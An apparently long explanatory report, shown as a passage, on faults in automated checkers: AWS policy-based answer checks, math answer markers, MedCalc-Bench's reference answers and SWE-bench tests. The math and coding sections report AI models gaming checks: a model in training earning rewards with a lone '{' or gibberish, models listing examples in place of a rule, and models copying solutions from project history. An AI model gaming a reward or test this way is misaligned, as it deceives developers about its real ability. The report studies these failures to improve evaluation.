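The service's fidelity report would not reveal the problem. The software produces it when a customer creates a policy from a document. The report scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, and links each rule to the statements that support it. This helps customers find rules that the software misread. But the report compares the rule with the uploaded document, and both contain the old limit, so it has the same weakness as CrowdStrike's validator.

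The shop might notice the fault by counting "invalid" verdicts. If the chatbot reads the new handbook, it will start refusing refunds between day 15 and day 30, and the count should rise in March. If the chatbot still reads the old handbook, the count won't change, and the shop may learn of the problem only when a customer arrives with a written promise of a refund.

### Tests that can change the rules

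AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test. In one, the scenario test, the solver generates a situation that the rules allow, and a person decides whether it should be possible. One example is a full-time employee with 3 months of service who is eligible for parental leave. The rule may grant leave to people with more than 12 months of service without saying that others can't have it, so the solver treats this case as possible. If the reviewer rejects it and explains why, the software proposes a change to the rules. This test doesn't involve translating customers' language, so a bad scenario points to a fault in the rules.

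A question-and-answer test pairs a question and answer in ordinary language with an expected verdict. For example, someone writes that they have worked full-time for 2 years, the answer grants them leave, and the test expects "valid". This tests both the translation into logic and the rules. If the test fails, AWS advises first checking whether the translation contains the right values, such as 24 months. If it does, the rule is probably wrong, though the expected verdict may also be wrong.

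Either kind of test could find the shop's outdated rule, but only if somebody who knows about the 14-day limit writes or reviews the test. The shop's old tests would all still pass. A new test would also miss the fault if it used day 10 or day 40, because the two limits give different results only from day 15 to day 30.

Since June 2026, customers have been able to let the service change a policy until it passes its tests. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the system works out the necessary changes itself. This could save a lot of work when the tests are right. But if an employee corrects the shop's rule to 14 days and forgets to update an old test that expects a refund on day 20 to be valid, the test will fail, and an obvious way to make it pass is to restore the 30-day limit.

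The customer has to approve every change before it takes effect, which protects the shop if the approver knows the current policy. Another precaution is to keep some tests out of the process. If the system has adjusted the rules to pass a set of tests, those results are weak evidence of how the rules will handle new questions.

A second new workflow rewrites variable descriptions so that the models disagree less often. Fewer answers will come back as ambiguous, but a misleading description could also lead all the models to the same wrong interpretation.

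### How well people can review rules

These safeguards depend on people noticing a wrong rule. The Ryanair study suggests human review helps. An and colleagues compared the software's draft with a version corrected by a person, on 62 test statements. The corrections reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the share of valid statements recognised from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, and only 18 statements should have failed, so the drop to zero is weak evidence. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad statement in ten would still accept none of 18 about 15% of the time.

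The review took several hours. AWS tells start-ups that they can turn an existing document into a working policy in 30 minutes, which may be true of a short, simple document. For the Ryanair policy, someone had to settle questions that the text left open, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

People find it hard to see what a set of formal rules allows, according to a study of 41 software engineers and graduate students in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026). The study used a different kind of policy, which controls who can open which files in cloud storage. In the hardest task, participants compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same access. When they read the raw code, only 39% recognised that no access had been removed. With a summary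 from a tool called PolicySummarizer, 93% did.

The tool first computes an exact description of the files that a policy allows people to open. This description can be thousands of characters long, so a language model shortens it, and a program measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the exact version instead. The short versions are patterns rather than sentences, such as a pattern that matches all files in a certain folder that end in ".mp3".

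All participants did the task with the raw code first and then repeated it with the tool, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the figure to about 70% at most.

Reviewers also need to look for rules that are too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models turn an 88-rule hospital policy into code and added rules from an existing tool server. They then applied the rules to recordings of agents working with health records. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as broad coverage of the policy, but they did not measure how many of the blocks were correct. They also warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too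 often.

A summary like PolicySummarizer's could list the differences between the shop's live policy and the corrected draft. The only difference would be that refunds between day 15 and day 30 are no longer allowed, which a manager could check against the handbook without reading any logic.

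## Programs that mark answers in mathematics and medicine

AWS's service tests an answer against many rules at once. A mathematics question usually has a single correct result, so a simpler program, an answer marker, can check an answer using only a reference answer. Markers often check far more answers than people could read.

### From a written answer to a reward

Suppose a question asks for an angle and the reference answer is π/4. The model puts its final answer, 45°, in a box. The marking program extracts "45°", puts it into a standard form, for example by removing spaces, and compares the result with π/4 as text, as a number within some tolerance, or with algebra software.

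*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of correct answers that a rule-based marker rejected. In one, the marker failed to match 45 degrees with π/4 radians, which is the same angle. In another, the reference answer was the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the marker rejected the model's equivalent answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

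In an evaluation, such a mistake costs the model one mark. In training, it also changes what the model learns. A common training method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The table shows the advantages when a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice.

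| What the marker does | First right answer | Second right answer | Each of the six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both right answers | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Accepts only the first | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the marker accepts π/4 and rejects 45°, training discourages 45° as much as a wrong answer. This may do little harm, since the model could learn to write angles in radians. But if the marker rejects both right answers, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is most likely on hard questions, where the model rarely gives a right answer.

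### How often markers reject right answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based markers that researchers often use in training. They took questions from four mathematics collections and one general science collection, had several models answer them, and used the language model GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions and almost always agreed with it.

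The table gives the false reject rates for answers from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Question set | Verl marker | Qwen-Math marker | Hugging Face marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

The Verl marker mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. According to the paper's summary, rule-based markers reject 14% of right answers on average. That matches the Verl marker's average on the four mathematics sets, but the other two average only 7% to 8%. For all three, at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right, even in general science.

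The markers rejected right answers more often when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and harder for rules to recognise. A false reject rate measured with an older model may therefore be too low for a newer, stronger one, even if the marker has not changed.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. The researchers had a model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics questions four times. A widely used marker called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of the answers, and 87,000 of those (38.5%) were right. The paper's summary wrongly gives the 38% as a share of "model-generated responses" rather than of rejected answers.

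Four answers to each of 250,000 questions make about a million answers, so the marker wrongly rejected roughly 9% of them. If nearly all the answers it accepted were right, its false reject rate was around 10%, close to what Huang and colleagues found in mathematics. This ignores answers without a box, which the researchers left out. The 38.5% figure is the share of the marker's rejections that were mistakes, so it shows how far to trust a rejection.

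To identify the mistakes, Xu and colleagues asked two language models to re-mark the rejected answers and counted an answer as right only if both agreed that it was. They then checked 200 of these by hand and found one error. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality.

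These mistakes also slowed training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 hard questions and re-marked the answers afterwards. On average, the marker had wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers at each step. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong for half of the questions, when only about 35% had no right answer. The model therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the questions, even though it had answered them correctly at least once. Adding a small language model to recover wrongly rejected answers raised scores by up to 10% and made training faster.

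### Rewrites that prove a marker wrong

Both of these studies relied on language models to decide which answers were right, and those models can make mistakes too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this problem by testing marking programs with metamorphic testing, a method normally used on models. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the program's output changes accordingly.

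The test rewrites a reference answer, such as ½, without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The marker then compares the rewritten answer with the original. If it rejects the rewritten answer, it has made a mistake, and nobody needs to judge the case. The tester can also add 1 to a numerical answer, and if the marker still accepts it, the marker has definitely accepted a wrong answer.

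Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four markers. About 3,000 of the answers came from public mathematics collections, and Xin created the other 2,000 to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Each marker's score includes only the forms it is meant to handle.

| Marker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
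| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage marker (text, then numbers, then algebra) | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

In both settings, Math-Verify, the Hugging Face marker from the earlier study, accepted ½ but rejected it when a full stop or a new line followed. Most of these failures would be easy to fix, although researchers had previously blamed such failures on the difficulty of reading mathematical notation. In its default setting, Math-Verify rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, and about the same share of rewritten sets.

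Math-Verify's two settings marked half of the equivalent answers differently. Two laboratories using the same software could therefore report quite different scores for the same answers, and papers rarely state the setting.

The three-stage marker crashed on 13% of equivalent answers but rejected none of the rest. Xin counts crashes separately because a marker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise get a false accept rate of zero.

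This marker also accepted some wrong answers, because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and rejected every one when the right answer was smaller. Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers. This is a specification error, because such a tolerance is sensible for a measured length but wrong for a count.

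Xin's test added stray full stops more often than models do, so its percentages are not false reject rates for real answers. The percentages also depend on the mix of reference answers. Without the invented reference answers, the text normaliser's score falls to 87.8% and it drops just behind the three-stage marker. The individual failures are certain, though, and anyone can reproduce them without a language model.

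### Replacing the rules with a model

A language model can easily recognise that 45° equals π/4, so it seems a natural replacement for rules. Huang and colleagues combined the two by using a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based Hugging Face marker had rejected. They used this combination to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and measured its average score on six mathematics tests.

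| Marker used in training | Best average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and an ordinary small model | 57.3 |
| Rules and a small model trained as a marker | 55.6 |

Adding the ordinary small model raised the score by 2.3 points and the training time by about a quarter. Training with the rules alone did not reach the same score, even when the researchers trained for longer.

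Huang and colleagues expected the specially trained marker to do better still. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the ordinary model it came from, and a larger share of its approvals were right. When it was used to give rewards in training, it worked well for about 450 steps. Then its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent marks for the model being trained fell. That model had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish.

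The fixed set had not revealed this weakness because its answers came from models trying to solve the problems. A model in training produces many new kinds of answer, so false accepts that are very rare at the start can become dominant. In general science, the model trained with this marker scored slightly lower after training than before (35.9% compared with 36.4%), while training with the rules alone raised the score to 41.4%.

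The researchers then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on several model-based markers. Empty symbols such as "{" fooled the specially trained marker 29.5% of the time. They also fooled the ordinary small model 23.6% of the time, although no model had exploited this weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suspect the model they were training was too weak to discover the trick. If so, a training run with no sign of cheating doesn't show that the marker is safe to use when training a stronger model.

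Larger markers were generally harder to fool, but not always. Empty symbols worked 0.4% of the time on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but 18.9% of the time on its mathematics version of the same size. Design also mattered. The tricks almost never worked on xVerify, a small model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout training.

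### Passing the test without finding the rule

A program that marks answers by fixed rules would not accept "{" as an answer to a mathematics question, but a model can still exploit such a program if the program checks too little. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers often treat these programs as exact, and that the developers of one training method, PRIME, called exact matching unhackable.

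In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and which way each one goes, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program marks the answer by applying the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checking whether it gives each one the right direction.

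Another specification error lets a model pass this check by answering "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This answer lists the examples instead of stating a rule, so it gives no direction for a new train.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the marker again on the same answer. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 becomes train 7, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. This is also a metamorphic test, but it rewrites the puzzle instead of the reference answer.

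Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, gave 368 answers that passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-5 mini gave none when set to reason briefly, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The full GPT-5 gave only 4. Most of these answers came from the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, while others looked like rules but named particular cars, which a person skimming them could easily miss.

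Helff and colleagues found no such answers from eight models that they believe were not trained with automatic markers, and they conclude that this training causes the behaviour. The comparison between models is weak evidence for that, partly because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models and the researchers had to guess. Two versions of the open model OLMo 3 were trained with automatic markers and gave no such answers either, though OLMo 3.1, which had more of this training, gave 13.

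A controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check with renamed trains, and kept everything else the same. From about step 250, the first copy's reward on the original check kept rising while its reward on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. This is one experiment with one small model and one type of puzzle, but it shows that training with a faulty marker can lead a model to list examples, and that a better marker can prevent this.

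Researchers still disagree about how much false accepts matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training works despite a fair number of false accepts, and any cheating was already present in the model beforehand. In the second, models discover false accepts during training and learn to exploit them more often. Both accounts could be right about different kinds of error. A marker that accepts wrong answers at random doesn't consistently reward any particular kind of wrong answer, whereas one that accepts every list or every "{" does. Xin cites work by Egashira and colleagues which found that the pattern of errors affects the outcome more than the overall error rate does.

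*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. It also shows that the information normally available during training is not enough, in general, to reveal false accepts. Developers therefore have to check some of the answers by another method, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, checking only some of the answers reduced false accepts and increased correct answers.

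### When the reference answers are wrong

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. This happened with *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a widely used medical test. Each question gives a model a patient's notes and asks for one of 55 standard scores or measurements, such as a score for the severity of pneumonia. For numerical answers, the marker accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer.

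The developers needed about 11,000 reference answers, too many for doctors to work out by hand. They used GPT-3.5 to match patients' notes with suitable questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant values from the notes. Hand-written Python programs then calculated the answers.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 answers in the test set. Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out each answer again from the notes, with web search and a calculator but without seeing the original answer. The researchers kept a new answer if at least four of the five copies agreed (or three, if another came close), which left 887 answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. In another 66 cases, the copies agreed that the notes did not contain enough information or that the question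 did not suit the patient. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

Three doctors then worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 cases, one doctor per case. For most of the cases, the doctor saw neither earlier answer.

| Answers compared with the doctors' | Agreed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11–33% |
| Recomputed | 37 of 50 (74%) | 60–84% |

The 20% does not mean that four-fifths of the whole test is wrong, because the researchers chose these cases from those where the two answers differed most. The recomputed answers also failed to match the doctors' in about a quarter of the cases. Ye and colleagues say that "at least" 27% of the original answers are likely wrong or impossible to compute, partly because they could not settle 160 difficult cases. However, the doctors sided with the original in 10 of the 50 cases. If the rest of the 286 were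 similar, about 229 of the original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. (For small whole-number scores, the doctors' comparison allowed a difference of one point, which favours the originals slightly.)

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) reached a lower figure in *From Scores to Steps*. They had a doctor review every entry that looked questionable and removed 108, about 10% of the test. They accepted the original answers for the rest, while Ye and colleagues recomputed every answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

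The wrong reference answers made good models look worse. Ye and colleagues marked four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 questions with settled answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original reference answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. Some of this rise may be misleading, because nearly all the corrected answers came from another language model, and the tested models could make the same mistakes.

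The marker also accepted some answers that were within 5% of the reference despite a mistake in the working. When Wang and colleagues marked each step of GPT-4o's work separately, including the choice of formula, the values taken from the notes and the arithmetic, the model's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The stricter marking also used a much smaller tolerance and relied on a language model, so the drop does not measure only lucky answers.

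Khandekar and colleagues published the test in June 2024, and its developers began releasing corrected versions in November 2025. People kept using the original after that. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published when it launched its healthcare product in 2026, and concluded that the company had probably used the original answers.

### Faulty formulas and misread notes

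A reference answer in MedCalc-Bench could go wrong at any of the three stages. In one case, GPT-3.5 matched a patient's notes with a question that asked for a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so there was no right answer. In another, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and recorded a value that no living person could have. This is a translation error, like the one AWS's service makes when it turns "2 years" into 2 months.

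The faults in the hand-written programs did not depend on a language model. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 programs with medical sources and found more than 20 errors. They include most of the kinds of fault seen in other checkers:

| Fault | Example from MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|
| Bug in the checker's own code | A program looked for "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease" |
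| Stale fact | A program for a liver score used a formula that has a newer version, MELD 3.0 |
| Coverage gap | A score for severe inflammation left out one of the blood-cell criteria |
| Wrong threshold | A pneumonia score added a point when blood urea nitrogen was above 19 mg/dL; the limit is 20 |
| Wrong factor | A program converted fentanyl patches with a factor of 0.13; American guidance from 2022 gives 2.4 |

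The misspelling produced no error message. The program never found any patient's recorded liver disease, so it added no points for it, and those patients' scores were too low. A similar mismatch between two names stopped another program from ever adding points for chronic illness. The lead test alert in Boston failed in much the same way, because the software treated a condition as false when it couldn't evaluate it.

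When GPT-4 misreads a value, usually only one patient's answer is wrong. A faulty formula produces wrong answers for every patient the fault affects, and a model trained on those answers can learn the fault as correct medicine. A programmer can correct all of those answers by changing one line, whereas correcting misread values means going back to each patient's notes.

Neither Ye nor Krohn-Grimberghe counted how many wrong answers came from each stage. Krohn-Grimberghe's own test on Verified, a later version of the benchmark, gives a small clue. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a strong model, tried the questions that a weaker model got wrong, and 58 of its answers still did not match the reference. Krohn-Grimberghe blamed the reference answer or the marking for 19 of them, and 10 of those came from the mismatch over chronic illness. Faulty formulas had therefore survived at least one round of corrections.

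Krohn-Grimberghe also argues that the benchmark measures the wrong skill, because it requires models to recall formulas that doctors look up. When the question included the formula, the score of one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, rose from 52% to 82%. The original score would have been misleading as a measure of clinical reasoning even if every reference answer had been right.

### Training on wrong answers

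Ye and colleagues also tested how wrong reference answers affect a model in training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the same 4,593 medical questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
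|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by doctors | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with settled answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Before training, both copies had scored 28% on the doctors' cases. Training on the original answers therefore still helped, but less than half as much.

The gap of 13.5 points on the doctors' cases amounts to about seven of the 50 questions. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which looks too narrow for such a small test. The interval seems to reflect how much the scores varied between stages of training rather than how much they would vary with different patients. The two sets of answers also differed most on these cases, so the choice of training answers had an unusually large effect.

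The second copy's lead of about 9 points on the 887 cases is based on many more questions, but Gemini produced nearly all the answers to those cases by the same method used for the second copy's training answers. Part of the lead could therefore come from learning patterns in Gemini's answers, including its mistakes. The second copy led by only about one point on three other sets of medical questions, two of which were later versions of MedCalc-Bench.

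## Unit tests that accept or reject AI-written code

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so benchmarks for coding models run the fixed program and test what it does, rather than compare it with a single reference answer. SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, takes its tests from the original human fix. Some of these tests reject correct fixes, and others accept wrong ones.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

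The problems in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, someone reported a fault or asked for a change, and a programmer submitted code to address it, along with unit tests.

The model gets the bug report and the code from before the human repair, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the model's version. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the human repair, so it should show whether the fault is gone. The second group passes both before and after the human repair, so it should show whether the model has broken anything else. The model's repair counts as correct only if it passes every test.

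The original programmers wrote their tests to check one repair they had already seen. A benchmark needs tests that accept every correct repair and reject every wrong one, which is much harder. The table shows three ways tests can fall short, using the earlier example of a login page that lets people in without a password.

| Test | What the test requires | A repair it misjudges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
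| Too narrow | The page rejects an empty password with the message "Enter your password" | The page rejects it with the message "Password missing" | False reject |
| Too wide | The page rejects an empty password and locks the account after five attempts | The page rejects it but never locks the account | False reject |
| Too weak | The page rejects an empty password | The page rejects it but lets people in if they type a space | False accept |

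### Three reviewers for each problem

By 2024, OpenAI had noticed that some of the problems were almost impossible to solve. In one, a user had reported that a function in the software library scikit-learn ignored an option called "copy". The test required the repaired function to display a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see.

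OpenAI and the benchmark's developers recruited 93 Python programmers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three reviewers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for unclear descriptions and for tests that might reject valid repairs. OpenAI dropped any problem that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3. In all, it dropped 68.3% of the problems. It chose 500 of the rest and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

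GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as they would if the review had removed unfair ones.

Both main questions for reviewers were about unfair rejection. Reviewers who thought a test was too easy to pass could say so only in a free-text field.

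### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Companies soon quoted Verified scores whenever they released a new model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

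| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the type of each variable. The human-written fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the test file loads that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. A model that writes the same code under another name fails before any test checks a diagram.

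The example of a wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The model is told that a function misses one solution of a certain kind of equation. The human fix dealt with three separate reports about this function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault they were told about but failed the tests for the other two reports.

Both sets of tests checked a particular repair, as their programmers intended. The specification error is in the benchmark's rule, which equates passing those tests with solving the problem in the description.

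### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, not to all 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests cause failures, so flawed problems are probably much more common in this group than in the rest. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in its review of the evidence on tests. If the engineers were right about the 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the full set is flawed, since the audit did not check the other 362.

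Even 82 flawed problems can make up a larger share of failures as models improve. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 problems in 2024, so the flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and the flawed ones could account for up to 86% of those. At that level, flawed tests may cause more of the failures than the model's own limits do.

Strong models solve some of the flawed problems, partly because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new "edit_only" option in Django, a package for building websites, but the description does not explicitly ask for it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1.

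SWE-bench Verified uses public projects, so their code often ends up in training data. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the human repair or details of the problem description for at least some problems. A narrow test can therefore reject a correct repair that a model worked out itself and accept a human repair that a model memorized. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

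### Tests too weak to notice a wrong repair

Audits that start from failed repairs will rarely find weak tests, because a weak test lets wrong repairs pass. To find weak tests, researchers have to recheck repairs that the benchmark accepted.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the human repairs and the models' accepted repairs. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 problems in Verified with tests that were too weak, and 92 of the 584 accepted repairs to those problems were wrong. One problem involved making a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both x and y had missing values, so a repair could pass and still stop with an error when only x had them.

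The marking program also had a bug. It uses regular expressions to read a log and identify which tests passed, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could read a comment as the test's name. The lists of required tests were wrong for 271 of the 500 problems, and 79 wrong repairs passed as a result. Together, weak tests and the faulty log reader let through 169 wrong repairs. Correcting both changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems on the leaderboard.

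*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, looked much harder for weak tests. A language model first wrote tests for the lines of code that each repair affects. It then wrote deliberately wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. The researchers regraded 11,041 accepted repairs from the top 30 systems and compared the results with those from the UTBoost tests.

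| Result | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where an accepted repair now failed | 10 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Accepted repairs now rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Systems whose rank changed | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Score of the top system, originally 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% |

The top system fell to fifth place under the SWE-ABS tests. Between 1% and 20% of accepted repairs look wrong, depending on how thorough the tests are.

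The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of repairs can never increase the number accepted, whether the new tests are good or bad. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their own tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 problems were too narrow, because they required details of the human repair. They corrected these tests before calculating the results in the table. Excluding those 53 problems reduces the number of rejected repairs to 1,683, or 15.2%.

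Their main example shows how hard it can be to tell a stronger test from an unfair one. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password. The new test also uses a number, and 25 accepted repairs fail it because they don't convert the number to text. The researchers call these repairs wrong. But the task, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another reviewer could reasonably say the new test checks for more than the task required.

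People often can't settle such cases even when they look closely. Wu and colleagues describe the PatchDiff study, which compared 877 accepted repairs with the human versions and found that 260 behaved differently on some input. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious repairs and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, which usually means the description doesn't specify what should happen. A simpler check, running all of the projects' own tests instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 of the 877 repairs were wrong.

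### The recommended successor

SWE-bench Pro, from the AI data company Scale AI, has 731 public problems. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* criticises other benchmarks for often removing ambiguous problems. The benchmark instead adds requirements to the problem descriptions, but its tests still come from the projects' history.

In a February update to the code page for its *SWE-Bench Pro* benchmark, Scale AI reported the removal of outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. These would presumably have started to reject correct repairs on 1 January 2026.

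In May 2026, the data company Datacurve published an audit that found "8% false positives and 25% false negatives" in Pro's marking. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported this as wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials. The two figures add up to a third only if both are shares of all the trials. If 8% is the share of wrong repairs that passed and 25% is the share of right repairs that failed, the share of wrong verdicts overall is between 8% and 25%. Datacurve had a reason to find faults, because it published the audit to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

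In July, OpenAI, which had recommended Pro, reached a similar conclusion about its quality. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged problem several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem.

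| Reviewers | Problems judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per problem | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems in a popular AI coding benchmark are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

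The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the problems are sound, the top model must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these have weak tests that are easy to pass. Some models also cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's stored history, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly to either audit.

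### What has replaced these benchmarks

OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers but did not name a successor to Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. The change raised OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 and moved it ahead of one of Anthropic's systems, although neither system had changed.

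According to Epoch AI, a research group, the DeepSWE benchmark has 113 problems written from scratch. Its hand-written tests check how the program behaves rather than how the code is written, so it should avoid many of the narrow tests found in older benchmarks. But *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, reports that one reference solution fails its own tests.

Researchers have also become more careful about reusing older problems. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) takes problems from Pro, DeepSWE and a third benchmark, but first uses a language model to screen out those with weak tests or tests that depend on one particular implementation.

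### Why expert review missed the flaws

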